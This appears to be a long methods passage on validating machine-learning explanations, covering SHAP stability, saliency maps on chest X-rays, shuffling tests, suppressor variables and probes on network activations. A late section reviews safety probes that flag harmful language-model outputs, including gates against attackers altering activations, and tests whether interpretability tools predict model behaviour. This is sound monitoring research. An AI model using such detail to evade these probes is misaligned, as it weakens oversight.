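Switching methods explains every case but uses more computation on the uncertain ones. Mikriukov and colleagues propose this without testing it, and it may not always help. More computation can reduce the sampling error in an approximate method such as LIME, but it can't make up for missing training data. SHAP values for a random forest can already be exact, yet the prediction they explain might have been different with another training sample.

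In the deferral experiments, the researchers added a little noise to a case's features and called the explanation stable if the feature rankings before and after had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.7. The table shows the results of deferring the most uncertain half of the cases for a random forest explained with SHAP.

| Dataset | Stable without a gate | Stable among explained cases | Share of all stable explanations kept |
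|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 74% | 57% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 61% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 57% |

The gate worked well on beans and rice but had a modest effect on wine, where uncertainty varied less between cases. Deferring half of the rice cases was excessive. If only 30% had been deferred, 99.8% of the remaining explanations would have been stable, and 80% of all stable explanations would have been kept. For a neural network explained with LIME, gating the wine data slightly lowered the average correlation, from 0.747 to 0.725.

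These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the test mixed cases with ten different levels of noise. More noise makes a case look more uncertain and also makes its explanation less stable, so the gate could partly be detecting how much noise the researchers had added. In a fairer test, they measured uncertainty before adding any noise and then applied the same noise to every group. The most uncertain third of cases still had much less stable explanations than the rest.

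Mikriukov and colleagues also conclude that explanations of uncertain predictions are less faithful to the model. When they replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values, confident predictions changed more than uncertain ones. This is weaker evidence, because an uncertain prediction often starts near the middle of the range and has less room to change. It would have been more informative to compare this effect with the effect of replacing low-ranked features.

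Another limitation is that the gate measures how stable predictions are, not how accurate. The models in these experiments predicted reasonably well, but the gate could easily pass a useless one. If a model has learned nothing from a very large dataset, all 20 bootstrap versions will predict roughly the average risk for everybody. Their variance will be tiny, so a fixed threshold will allow every explanation. A threshold set at the median will defer half the explanations whether the model is excellent or worthless. A check on single predictions can therefore supplement a whole-model threshold but can't replace it.

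Uncertainty also does not show whether people will find an explanation sensible. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, asked people who knew football to rate 1,050 explanations of a model that estimates the chance of a shot becoming a goal, with five ratings per explanation. The model had an AUC of 0.81, but its confidence did not separate well-rated explanations from badly rated ones (AUC 0.46). REX, a classifier the team trained on such ratings, reached 0.64.

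REX withholds the prediction along with the explanation and passes the decision to a person. But it depends on its raters' judgement. If doctors reject a correct explanation because it contradicts their expectations, as they might with the kidney disease model that predicted a lower risk for older hospital patients, REX will learn to withhold similar explanations.

### Heatmaps on wrong chest X-ray findings

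Developers of medical imaging classifiers often hope that a heatmap will help a doctor notice a wrong prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmaps contain the information needed for this. They trained two neural networks, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each of up to 12 possible findings per X-ray, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung.

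Between 47% and 66% of the networks' flags were wrong, depending on the network and site. To measure how plausible a heatmap looked, the team divided the share of its colour that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A heatmap spread evenly over the image scores 1. For the convolutional network, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags, and fewer than 3% of flags scored below 1. A doctor checking whether these heatmaps fell on the chest would have objected to almost none of them.

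The next table shows how well two signals separated the convolutional network's correct flags from its wrong ones. Confidence here means how far the network's score exceeded the threshold for flagging a finding.

| Site | Wrong flags | AUC of heatmap score | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.62 | 0.69 |

For the transformer, the heatmap score was close to chance at all three sites, and confidence was again better. But confidence is still a weak signal. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags reduced the share that were wrong from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the highest heatmap scores reduced it to 50%.

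The team also tested whether heatmaps add anything to confidence. They fitted a formula combining the two on NIH patients and applied it to other patients. The data could not support an improvement in AUC of more than 0.011 at any site. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, adding heatmaps lowered the AUC by 0.023. At the NIH, flags with more chest-centred heatmaps were slightly more often wrong than others with similar confidence, but in Hanoi they were more often right, so the formula's adjustment for heatmaps went in the wrong direction there. Most of this reversal probably came from differences in which findings the network flagged at each hospital.

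The heatmap score is a crude measure, since a heatmap can lie entirely on the chest and still highlight the wrong part of a lung. A radiologist might notice such a mistake, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test any readers. They compared the convolutional network's heatmaps with outlines drawn by radiologists at Stanford. The brightest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points that other radiologists marked. Heatmaps therefore miss the outline too often for a miss to be a clear warning.

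The study also found a failure that a gate based on AUC would miss. At Stanford, the convolutional network ranked X-rays for fluid in the lungs with an AUC of 0.83, but with a threshold tuned at the NIH, it flagged only one of the 121 real cases. A hospital adopting such a model has to check its yes-or-no decisions as well as its ranking, and may need to set new thresholds.

### What to show when an explanation is withheld

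An empty space where an explanation usually appears could mean a software fault, or that the case is too simple to need one. The clinic's software should say that it has withheld the explanation, why, and what the doctor should do instead:

> No risk score or explanation is available for this patient. In tests on 400 similar patients (over 80 and taking more than ten medicines), the model identified who would come back no better than chance. You will need to assess this patient without the model.

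This message leaves out the prediction too, which is right when the model fails for a whole group, because a score can still influence a doctor without an explanation. If the model predicts well for similar patients and only the explanation is unstable, the clinic can show the score with its error rate and leave out the chart. Doctors may decide about as well without it. In the fraud experiment described earlier, analysts who saw only the model's score did about as well as those who also saw explanations.

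The clinic also has to decide how many cases to hand over to its staff. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by how many decisions people have time to make. The clinic should then check which patients lose their explanations most often, because epistemic uncertainty tends to be high for groups with few training cases, and a gate could repeatedly give small minorities less information than everyone else. Patients who appeal a decision should still get a description of how the model reached it, with the error rate, even if the doctor's screen didn't show it.

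None of these studies tested how people respond when an explanation is missing. One danger is that users will treat the explanations they do see as approved. In Hanoi, 42% of the convolutional network's more confident flags were still wrong, so doctors need to see the error rate even beside explanations that pass.

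## Checks a model needs after it passes

A classifier can beat chance by a wide margin and still give a misleading ranking of its features. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, Ramón González trained twelve kinds of classifier, all of which beat chance. For five of them, SHAP assigned most of the importance to a feature the classifier did not need.

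### A gene column that worked like an ID number

Neoantigens are fragments of mutated proteins that tumour cells display and healthy cells don't. A personalised cancer vaccine can include only a few dozen, so its makers need to predict which ones will provoke an immune response. González used a database of 199 neoantigens tested in the laboratory, of which 129 had provoked an immune response. The seven features included the gene each neoantigen came from and its HLA variant, the version of the molecule that holds it on the cell's surface.

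Under nested cross-validation, the classifiers had AUCs between 0.702 and 0.817. With these class sizes, the standard error under chance is about 0.043, so even the lowest AUC is more than four standard errors above 0.5. González then computed SHAP values, which depended heavily on the kind of classifier.

| Kind of classifier | Gene's share of SHAP total | HLA variant's share |
|---|---|---|
| Five that give each gene its own weight, such as logistic regression | 68.7–81.7% | 8.4–14.3% |
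| Six based on decision trees | 0–3.7% | 36.9–59.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 20.4% | 23.2% |

To find out which feature mattered, González removed the gene and repeated the whole cross-validation. Average balanced accuracy fell only from 0.719 to 0.714, and six of the twelve classifiers did better without the gene. Removing the HLA variant as well lowered the average to 0.629 and made every classifier worse. The score of the most accurate classifier, linear discriminant analysis, fell from 0.760 to 0.713 without the gene, but it varied by about 0.1 from fold to fold, so the drop is weak evidence that the gene helped.

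González also shuffled the genes among the neoantigens, so that the gene column couldn't predict anything, and refitted the classifiers. Yet in four of the five classifiers that weight each gene, the real column's SHAP share was only 0.98 to 1.04 times the shuffled column's. The fifth, a support vector machine, had a ratio of 1.45, but González drew no conclusion from it because its results with shuffled genes varied implausibly little.

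The database has 173 genes for 199 neoantigens, and 153 of those genes appear only once. A classifier that weights each gene can therefore use the column almost like an ID number, fitting each weight to a single neoantigen. In a simple linear model with only this column and a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, the weight of gene $g$ is

$$b_g=\frac{m_g}{m_g+\lambda}\,(\bar y_g-\bar y)$$

where $m_g$ is the number of neoantigens from that gene, $\bar y_g$ is the share of them that provoked a response, and $\bar y$ is the share in the whole database, about 0.65. If $\lambda$ is 1, a gene that appears once gets a weight of 0.18 if its neoantigen provoked a response and −0.32 if it didn't. The column then moves the predictions by about 0.23 on average. Shuffling the genes changes which gene gets which weight but hardly affects the sizes of the weights. A meaningless category with 80 neoantigens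 would typically move the predictions by only 0.04, because chance differences average out in a larger group.

The weights don't help with new neoantigens, most of which come from genes that weren't in the training data. The weights dominated the SHAP results because González computed SHAP values on the neoantigens used to train the classifiers.

The tree-based classifiers avoided the problem partly because of their settings. The random forest, for example, had to leave at least three neoantigens on each side of a split, and only three genes appear that often. Tree-based models can still have this problem in general. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) warns that SHAP, like impurity importance, can be biased towards features with many categories.

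### Shuffling or removing a column

An analyst can run the shuffling check on any suspicious feature:

1. Compute the feature's importance in the real model.
2. Shuffle its values among the cases, leaving the outcomes and the other features as they are.
3. Refit the model and compute the importance again.
4. Repeat the shuffling and refitting many times, and compare the real importance with the shuffled ones.

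Permutation importance also shuffles a column, but only after training. Refitting the model on the shuffled column lets it memorise the shuffled values, as it may have memorised the real ones.

This check can miss a useful feature. In the classifiers that weight each gene, the HLA variant's share averaged only 1.03 times its shuffled share, even though removing the variant made all of these classifiers less accurate. In the tree-based classifiers, the ratio averaged 3.01.

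Removing a feature measures more directly whether the model needs it:

1. Score the whole model-building procedure with nested cross-validation.
2. Remove the feature and repeat the procedure on the same folds, including any tuning.
3. Compare the two scores, with a confidence interval for the difference.
4. Repeat the comparison with groups of related features removed together.

Removing features one at a time can hide the importance of information they share. If the clinic records both age and year of birth, removing either one alone doesn't change the model's performance, but removing both could severely reduce it.

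Refitting for every feature can also take too long. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) describes a faster method. It predicts a feature from all the others, shuffles only the part that could not be predicted, and measures how much accuracy the existing model loses. Age would get a score near zero if year of birth were also in the data, because there would be almost nothing left to shuffle.

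Chamma and colleagues tested conditional permutation importance on simulated data with 300 cases and 100 features in correlated groups. As the correlations rose, ordinary permutation importance flagged too many useless features as significant, while the conditional version kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%. The two methods ranked the features about equally well, so the conditional version's advantage was in separating useful features from useless ones.

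### Comparing models that predict the same thing

González would have missed the problem by running SHAP only on logistic regression. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often such disagreements occur, using four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. It compared the models in pairs, using only test cases that all five put in the same class, about two thirds of the total. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the two models' SHAP rankings had a Spearman correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

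Linear and tree-based models can give different feature importances because they represent combinations of features differently. Suppose age raises the risk of readmission only for patients who take many medicines. A tree can learn this, so age's contribution to its prediction depends on the number of medicines. A plain logistic regression applies the same weight for age to every patient, so more data won't remove the difference between the two models.

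The 35.4% figure needs some qualification. Models "match" in this study if they predict the same class, even if one predicts a 51% risk and the other 99%. Thackshanaramana also used different SHAP algorithms for the trees and the logistic regression, which may explain some of the disagreement. The gap between the two average correlations was 0.08 with LIME on five of the datasets, compared with 0.26 with SHAP.

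A further experiment was designed to rule out random variation in training as the cause of disagreement between models. Two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression disagreed substantially in 61.9% of comparisons. But XGBoost uses no random sampling by default, so the two XGBoost models were probably identical, and their agreement shows little about how much a ranking would change with new training data.

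Models with similar performance can also disagree on other importance scores. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares permutation importance across such models. One feature's rescaled importance was near 0 or near 1 for most models in a set of small decision trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 for many models in a broader set that included other kinds of model.

The clinic can compare models as follows:

1. Choose several different kinds of model in advance, such as a penalised regression and a boosted tree model.
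2. Put each one through the performance gate.
3. Compute the same importance score on the same held-out patients for every model that passes.
4. Where the rankings disagree, remove the disputed feature from each model, refit, and compare performance.

Majority vote is not a reliable way for the clinic to settle disagreements between models. Five of González's classifiers ranked the gene first, but removing it showed that the ranking misrepresented its usefulness. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that disagreement does not prove that models work in fundamentally different ways, since they may only be dividing credit differently among correlated features.

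In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino used simulated data with 50,000 rows and 50 features to test how correlation between features affects importance rankings. They fitted four kinds of model, applied four explanation methods and repeated the simulation 500 times. With independent features, the rankings almost always matched the order of the true coefficients. When the features had a median correlation of about 0.20, typical agreement with the true order fell to between 0.3 and 0.8. They suggest grouping related features and reporting importance for each group. This could help a clinic find out whether patients' general frailty matters, but not decide which blood test to buy.

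Refitting the model on separate groups of patients is also necessary. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports SHAP rankings from 100 models of credit card default. One variable came first in 96 of them and second in the other four, but variables in the middle of the ranking changed position from model to model. A stability check would not have exposed González's gene column, because a column with a new name for almost every case will probably come first in every sample, whether or not it is useful.

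### Testing each score against shuffled labels

The label-permutation test for performance already refits the model on shuffled labels, so the analyst can save the importance scores from each round as reference values for every feature. The analyst can then use the same formula as in the performance test to get a p-value for each feature, but has to correct these p-values for the number of features and models tested.

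This test would have caught the gene column, because a classifier can memorise shuffled labels gene by gene just as easily as real ones.

*A longitudinal study of changes in depressive symptoms and risk factors* (Gallucci, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of test on data from 783 heart-failure patients in Karachi. The researchers sorted the patients by whether their depressive symptoms stayed mild, improved, worsened or persisted over six months. For each pattern, they trained a random forest on 32 features to separate the patients who followed it from the rest. All four forests performed better than chance. The researchers then compared every importance score with scores from 1,000 rounds of shuffled labels, which meant 128 tests (4 forests × 32 features). If none of the features had mattered, about six tests would still have been significant at the 5% level.

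Gallucci and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts the $i$-th to

$$\tilde p_{(i)}=\min_{k\ge i}\frac{m\,p_{(k)}}{k}$$

Thirteen of the 128 scores remained significant. A reader can calculate from their adjusted p-values how many shuffled scores equalled or exceeded each real score.

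| Rank of p-value | Shuffled scores at least as high, out of 1,000 | Unadjusted p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.026 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.004 | 0.046 |
| 12 and 13 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.049 |

The last two findings both concern class 3 heart failure, which significantly limits physical activity. One more high shuffled score for either would have made both non-significant. More shuffles would make results near the threshold more certain. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by 128, would also require more shuffles, because 1,000 cannot produce a p-value low enough to pass it.

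The team kept the forest settings chosen for the real labels, a shortcut that may have made the p-values somewhat inaccurate. The test can also miss weaker predictors if the importance scores are shares of a total. In the real model, a strong feature's large share leaves less for the others than they would have with shuffled labels.

A model's features still need careful interpretation after it achieves a significant score. Social stress and disability were positively associated with improvement, but they may have identified who was depressed at the start. Only patients with moderate or severe symptoms at the start could be in the improving group, and they tended to have more stress and disability. The association therefore doesn't show that stress and disability help people recover. Gallucci and colleagues recognised this and compared groups with similar starting symptoms. Among patients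 who were already depressed, poor quality of life and class 3 heart failure were associated with persistent symptoms.

### Heatmaps that follow bright pixels

With images, an explanation may reflect the picture more than the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained neural networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. They prepared three versions of the data:

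- a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that it was a useful clue
- the same watermark on half of each, so that it was no clue at all
- no watermark

Networks trained on photographs where a watermark helped distinguish cats from dogs learned to rely on it. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar photographs but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

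Clark and colleagues then applied five methods that score the importance of each pixel. For all three kinds of network, the watermark area scored about twice the image average when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45–67% of the variation in these scores, while whether it had been useful in training explained only 2–3%. The highest scores came from networks that had never seen a watermark before. If the scores reflected what a network had learned, they should have been highest for networks trained to use the watermark.

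Much of the effect came from brightness. Image files usually represent bright pixels with high numbers. The team reversed this scale and retrained the networks. Their accuracy was similar, but two of the methods, including a version of SHAP, gave the area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent.

These results cover only networks that classify photographs and explanation methods at their default settings. The five methods did not include LIME, so the results don't overturn the husky experiment, in which LIME's explanations highlighted snow. They do suggest checking similar cases by training a second network on photographs in which snow is equally common behind wolves and huskies, then seeing whether its heatmaps also highlight the snow. Testing both networks on huskies in snow would be better still, because it directly measures how often they mistake huskies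 for wolves.

### Features that help without being related to the outcome

An importance score can also mislead when the model is perfect and the explanation describes it correctly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse an example with two features. Let $z$ be 1 for patients with a disease and −1 for those without it, in equal numbers. A blood test measures $z$, but the temperature of the machine adds an error $\eta$. A sensor in the machine records that error:

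$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta$$

The model $x_1-x_2$ equals $z$, so it identifies every patient correctly. The sensor reading is unrelated to the disease, but the model needs it to remove the error from the blood test. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

The table shows the results if the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.

| Measure | Blood test | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
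| AUC of the feature alone | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| SHAP importance | 1.79 | 1.60 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 10 | 8 |
| Fall in AUC after removing the feature and refitting | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The sensor gets 47% of the total SHAP importance, and removing it makes the model perform much worse. More data wouldn't change this. If the sensor recorded only half the error, the model would double the sensor's reading, and anyone comparing the weights would think the sensor was twice as important as the blood test.

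*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats assigning importance to suppressors as a mistake. Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. That definition suits a researcher looking for signs of the disease, but not an engineer deciding whether the machine needs a sensor. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that these are different questions, each with its own definition of an irrelevant feature. The sensor reading is irrelevant by itself but relevant once the blood test is known.

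Analysts can detect a possible suppressor by listing each feature's own association with the outcome beside its importance. The Haufe score is a similar check, and it is zero for the sensor, as it was for the head-motion connection in the brain-imaging example. But a feature with no association of its own may also be part of a combination that predicts the outcome. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, two independent conditions are each present half of the time, and the outcome occurs when exactly one of them is present. Neither condition predicts the outcome alone, but together they determine it.

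### Why the checks cannot establish causation

Suppose 20% of the clinic's patients who take many medicines return within a month, compared with 5% of the others. The medicines might be causing the returns, in which case prescribing fewer medicines would prevent some returns. Or an unrecorded illness might be causing both more prescriptions and more returns, in which case prescribing fewer medicines would not change how many patients return. Both explanations can produce the same patient records.

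Every check here uses only those records and models trained on them, so the results would be the same under either explanation. Shuffling the number-of-medicines column, for example, changes the numbers the software receives but not what any patient takes. Under either explanation, the number of medicines could score higher than its shuffled copy, prove essential when removed, rank first in every kind of model and pass a corrected significance test.

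A more accurate model doesn't solve this problem because, as Del Giudice (2024) notes in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, a model can predict well with the wrong causal structure. The direction of an effect may also be unclear. Gallucci and colleagues could not tell whether severe heart failure had caused depression or depression had made patients' heart symptoms worse. Patients with depression may also have reported greater physical limitations.

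Raskutti and colleagues show that association and causation coincide if researchers assign a feature's values at random. If the clinic randomly chose which patients had a pharmacist review and reduce their medicines, the two groups' unrecorded illnesses would differ only by chance. A difference in readmissions larger than chance could explain would then be evidence that the review itself had an effect. A feature ranking can help the clinic decide which changes to test this way.

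## Probes and other classifiers trained on a neural network's internals

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called its activations. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that is trained to detect a concept using one layer's activations as its features. For example, a researcher can run film reviews through a language model, record the layer's activations for each review, and train a probe to separate positive reviews from negative ones. If the probe does well on held-out reviews, the researcher may conclude that the model has learned to represent sentiment.

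Beating a coin flip is not enough to support that conclusion, because the activations of an untrained network also carry information about its input. Suppose a network gives each word $w$ a random vector $e_w$ and averages the vectors over a review of $n$ words, producing $h$. A linear probe with weights $u$ then computes

$$u\cdot h=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u\cdot e_{w_i}$$

The product $u\cdot e_w$ is a score for the word $w$, so training the probe means finding a high score for "wonderful" and a low one for "dull". With vectors of 768 numbers, the probe can usually give any 768 words whatever scores fit best. The probe is an ordinary word-counting classifier, and the network has only replaced each word with a random vector.

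A label-permutation test would not expose the problem, because the probe would score far better on the real labels than on shuffled ones even though the network had learned nothing.

### The dead salmon and the randomised network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) names the problem after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the neuroscientists had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

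In their own version of the salmon study, Méloux and colleagues used BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's activations. Several summary measures of the activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation. A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations, as it did in the salmon study, but it would not remove the probe's success, because the words in the sentences do predict sentiment.

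Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample or the random seed, or the analyst ran many tests without a correction.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, the analyst shows that a probe can detect a concept and reports that the network computes it.

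The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the deeper problem, because collecting more of the same data doesn't solve it. In their example, two parts of a network, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off either part alone doesn't change the output, so "the network works through A" and "the network works through B" fit equally well. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only B, and the same experiment on B rules out the explanation that uses only A.

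Méloux and colleagues propose a test to deal with the random BERT. It works like the label-permutation test but randomises the network instead of the labels. The analyst trains the same kind of probe on many copies of the network with random weights and compares their scores with the real network's score. As few as 20 copies can be enough for a p-value below 0.05, but Méloux and colleagues used 100 for each of three tasks.

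| Task | Network | What they randomised | Result for the real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences | BERT | All weights | Every layer beats guessing, but none beats the random copies |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | All weights | Only the middle layers beat the random copies |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | Everything except the word vectors | The final layers beat the random copies |

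BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the random copies, and a larger sample or a harder task might separate the trained model from those copies. But an analyst who compared these probes only with guessing would have reported large effects at every layer.

In the geography task, a probe on Pythia's word vectors alone reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing those vectors through random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The real final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies, but Méloux and colleagues describe the improvement as slight. The random copies all scored nearly the same, so even a small gain was many standard deviations.

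The choice of what to randomise also determines what the test can show. Pythia learned its word vectors in training, so the 0.45 reflects something the model learned, and the test only measures whether the later layers add to it. A probe that passes either version shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

### Predicting the properties of words

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method called property inference. Psychologists compiled lists of the properties that people associate with words, such as "has a tail" for "dog". Researchers train a simple model to predict these properties from a language model's word vectors, and treat a high score as evidence that the vectors contain knowledge of those properties.

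Abdelhalim and colleagues repeated the procedure with BERT's vectors on three lists, then replaced the properties with meaningless ones. In the shuffled version, they assigned properties to each word at random, keeping the list as sparse as before, and in the random version they replaced every value with noise. They also estimated the highest score the method could reach by using each list to predict itself.

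| Property list | Real properties | Highest possible | Shuffled properties | Highest possible when shuffled | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

The McRae and Buchanan scores measure the overlap between predicted and listed properties, and the Binder scores are correlations. The shuffled scores are 33–41% of the real ones, and the fully random scores are close to zero. These figures don't support Abdelhalim and colleagues' claim that shuffled properties did nearly as well as real ones, and the vectors seem to contain some information about the real properties. But the experiment does show that the baseline for this method is well above zero. On the McRae list, shuffled properties scored 0.10, which makes the score of 0.25 for real properties less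 impressive.

In another test, they replaced each word's correct category with a random one, so that a dog might no longer be an animal, and left its other properties unchanged. The McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They concluded that the method is insensitive to meaning, but the drop would also be small if categories make up a small part of each word's list. Scoring the categories separately would show which explanation is right.

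### Separate gates for prediction and interpretation

A developer may want a probe to warn that a language model is about to produce something harmful. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, point out that recognising a harmful request is a different task from predicting a harmful response. In one example, a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused. A probe trained to detect harmful requests correctly gave a high score (0.998), and a probe trained to predict unsafe responses correctly gave a low one (0.069).

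Li and colleagues set eleven gates for such probes. Eight test the probe's predictions, and two test the claim that the network uses what the probe has found. The last measures how far the AUC falls when an attacker alters the activations, and it has no pass mark. The table shows the verdicts for one probe, with an AUC of 0.923, on the language model Qwen3-8B.

| Gate | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
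| Data | The training examples represent the intended concept | Pass |
| Layer | The chosen layer is in the middle or later part of the network | Pass |
| Shortcuts | Paraphrasing the prompts lowers the AUC by less than 0.15 | Pass |
| Transfer | AUC of at least 0.75 on kinds of harm absent from training | Pass |
| Length | Controlling for text length changes little | Partial |
| Natural text | AUC of at least 0.70 on real conversations | Partial |
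| Input only | AUC at least 0.10 above a probe on the input word vectors | Pass |
| Shuffled labels | AUC within 0.05 of 0.5 after training on shuffled labels | Pass |
| Agreement (causal) | Three estimates of the effect on each response correlate at 0.6 or more | Fail |
| Specificity (causal) | Removing the probe's direction costs less than 2% on tests of other abilities | Fail |

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can push the activations along that direction, or remove it, and see how the responses change. For Qwen3-8B, three pairs of methods for estimating this effect were compared, and no pair's estimates reached a correlation of 0.6. Removing the direction also lowered the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 25% to 22%. These results leave the claim that the direction affects responses unsupported, however well the probe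 predicts. They don't rule out an effect, since the methods may measure different things and the cutoff of 0.6 is a choice.

The predictive tests that the probe passed also need careful interpretation. The probe's AUC was 0.611 higher than its rival's, but the rival, a list of 16 refusal patterns, had an AUC of only about 0.31. The test prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and the paraphrasing test left those numbers in place, so it could not detect the leak. Some verdicts came from tests on the whole model family rather than on this probe.

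Li and colleagues later ran a study that fixed the numbering and kept repeated requests out of both training and test data. A new probe on Llama's activations, recorded before the model had written anything, predicted unsafe responses with an AUC of 0.983. Among harmful requests alone the AUC was 0.973, so the probe was not just detecting harmful requests. For the other three models it was between 0.889 and 0.938. Other language models judged the responses to produce the labels, so errors the judges share could affect the scores. Still, this is good evidence for using such probes to predict responses, and a developer who only needs a warning can do without the causal gates.

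### Whether interpretability tools add to the transcript

Some newer tools describe a network's activations in words. An analyst who reads such a description has usually also read the transcript (the prompt and the model's response). The tool therefore has to beat the baseline of predicting the model's behaviour from the transcript alone.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran this comparison at Anthropic. They first collected odd behaviours from ordinary use and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a random-number function and misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused the error.

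Each test became a question for a second AI model, the predictor: would this edit change how often the behaviour occurs? The correct answer was yes if the rate had moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it had moved by at most 15. One version of the predictor saw only the transcript. The others could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
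- a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into features with short labels

The table shows the AUC on 1,294 questions about Gemma for three predictors.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
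| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and the output per call for Opus, AUC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for a second target model, and also when another AI model searched overnight for better prompts and settings.

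The predictors used the tools. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated that phrase without mentioning the surrounding code, which suggested a memorised association, and the predictor correctly changed its prediction. In another case, Gemma had copied the name of a video streamer from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

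Overall, the gains and losses cancelled out. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. They stated that the edited part caused the behaviour in only 3 of the 479 cases where it did. Vaguer clues appeared more often, in 47% of cases where the edit mattered and 30% where it didn't, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by just 0.001.

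Supporters of these tools often argue that their main use is to suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases where an autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, described each behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for likely causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases is a small sample, and the descriptions may have hinted at the known causes, but the result suggests that these discoveries did not require access to the activations.

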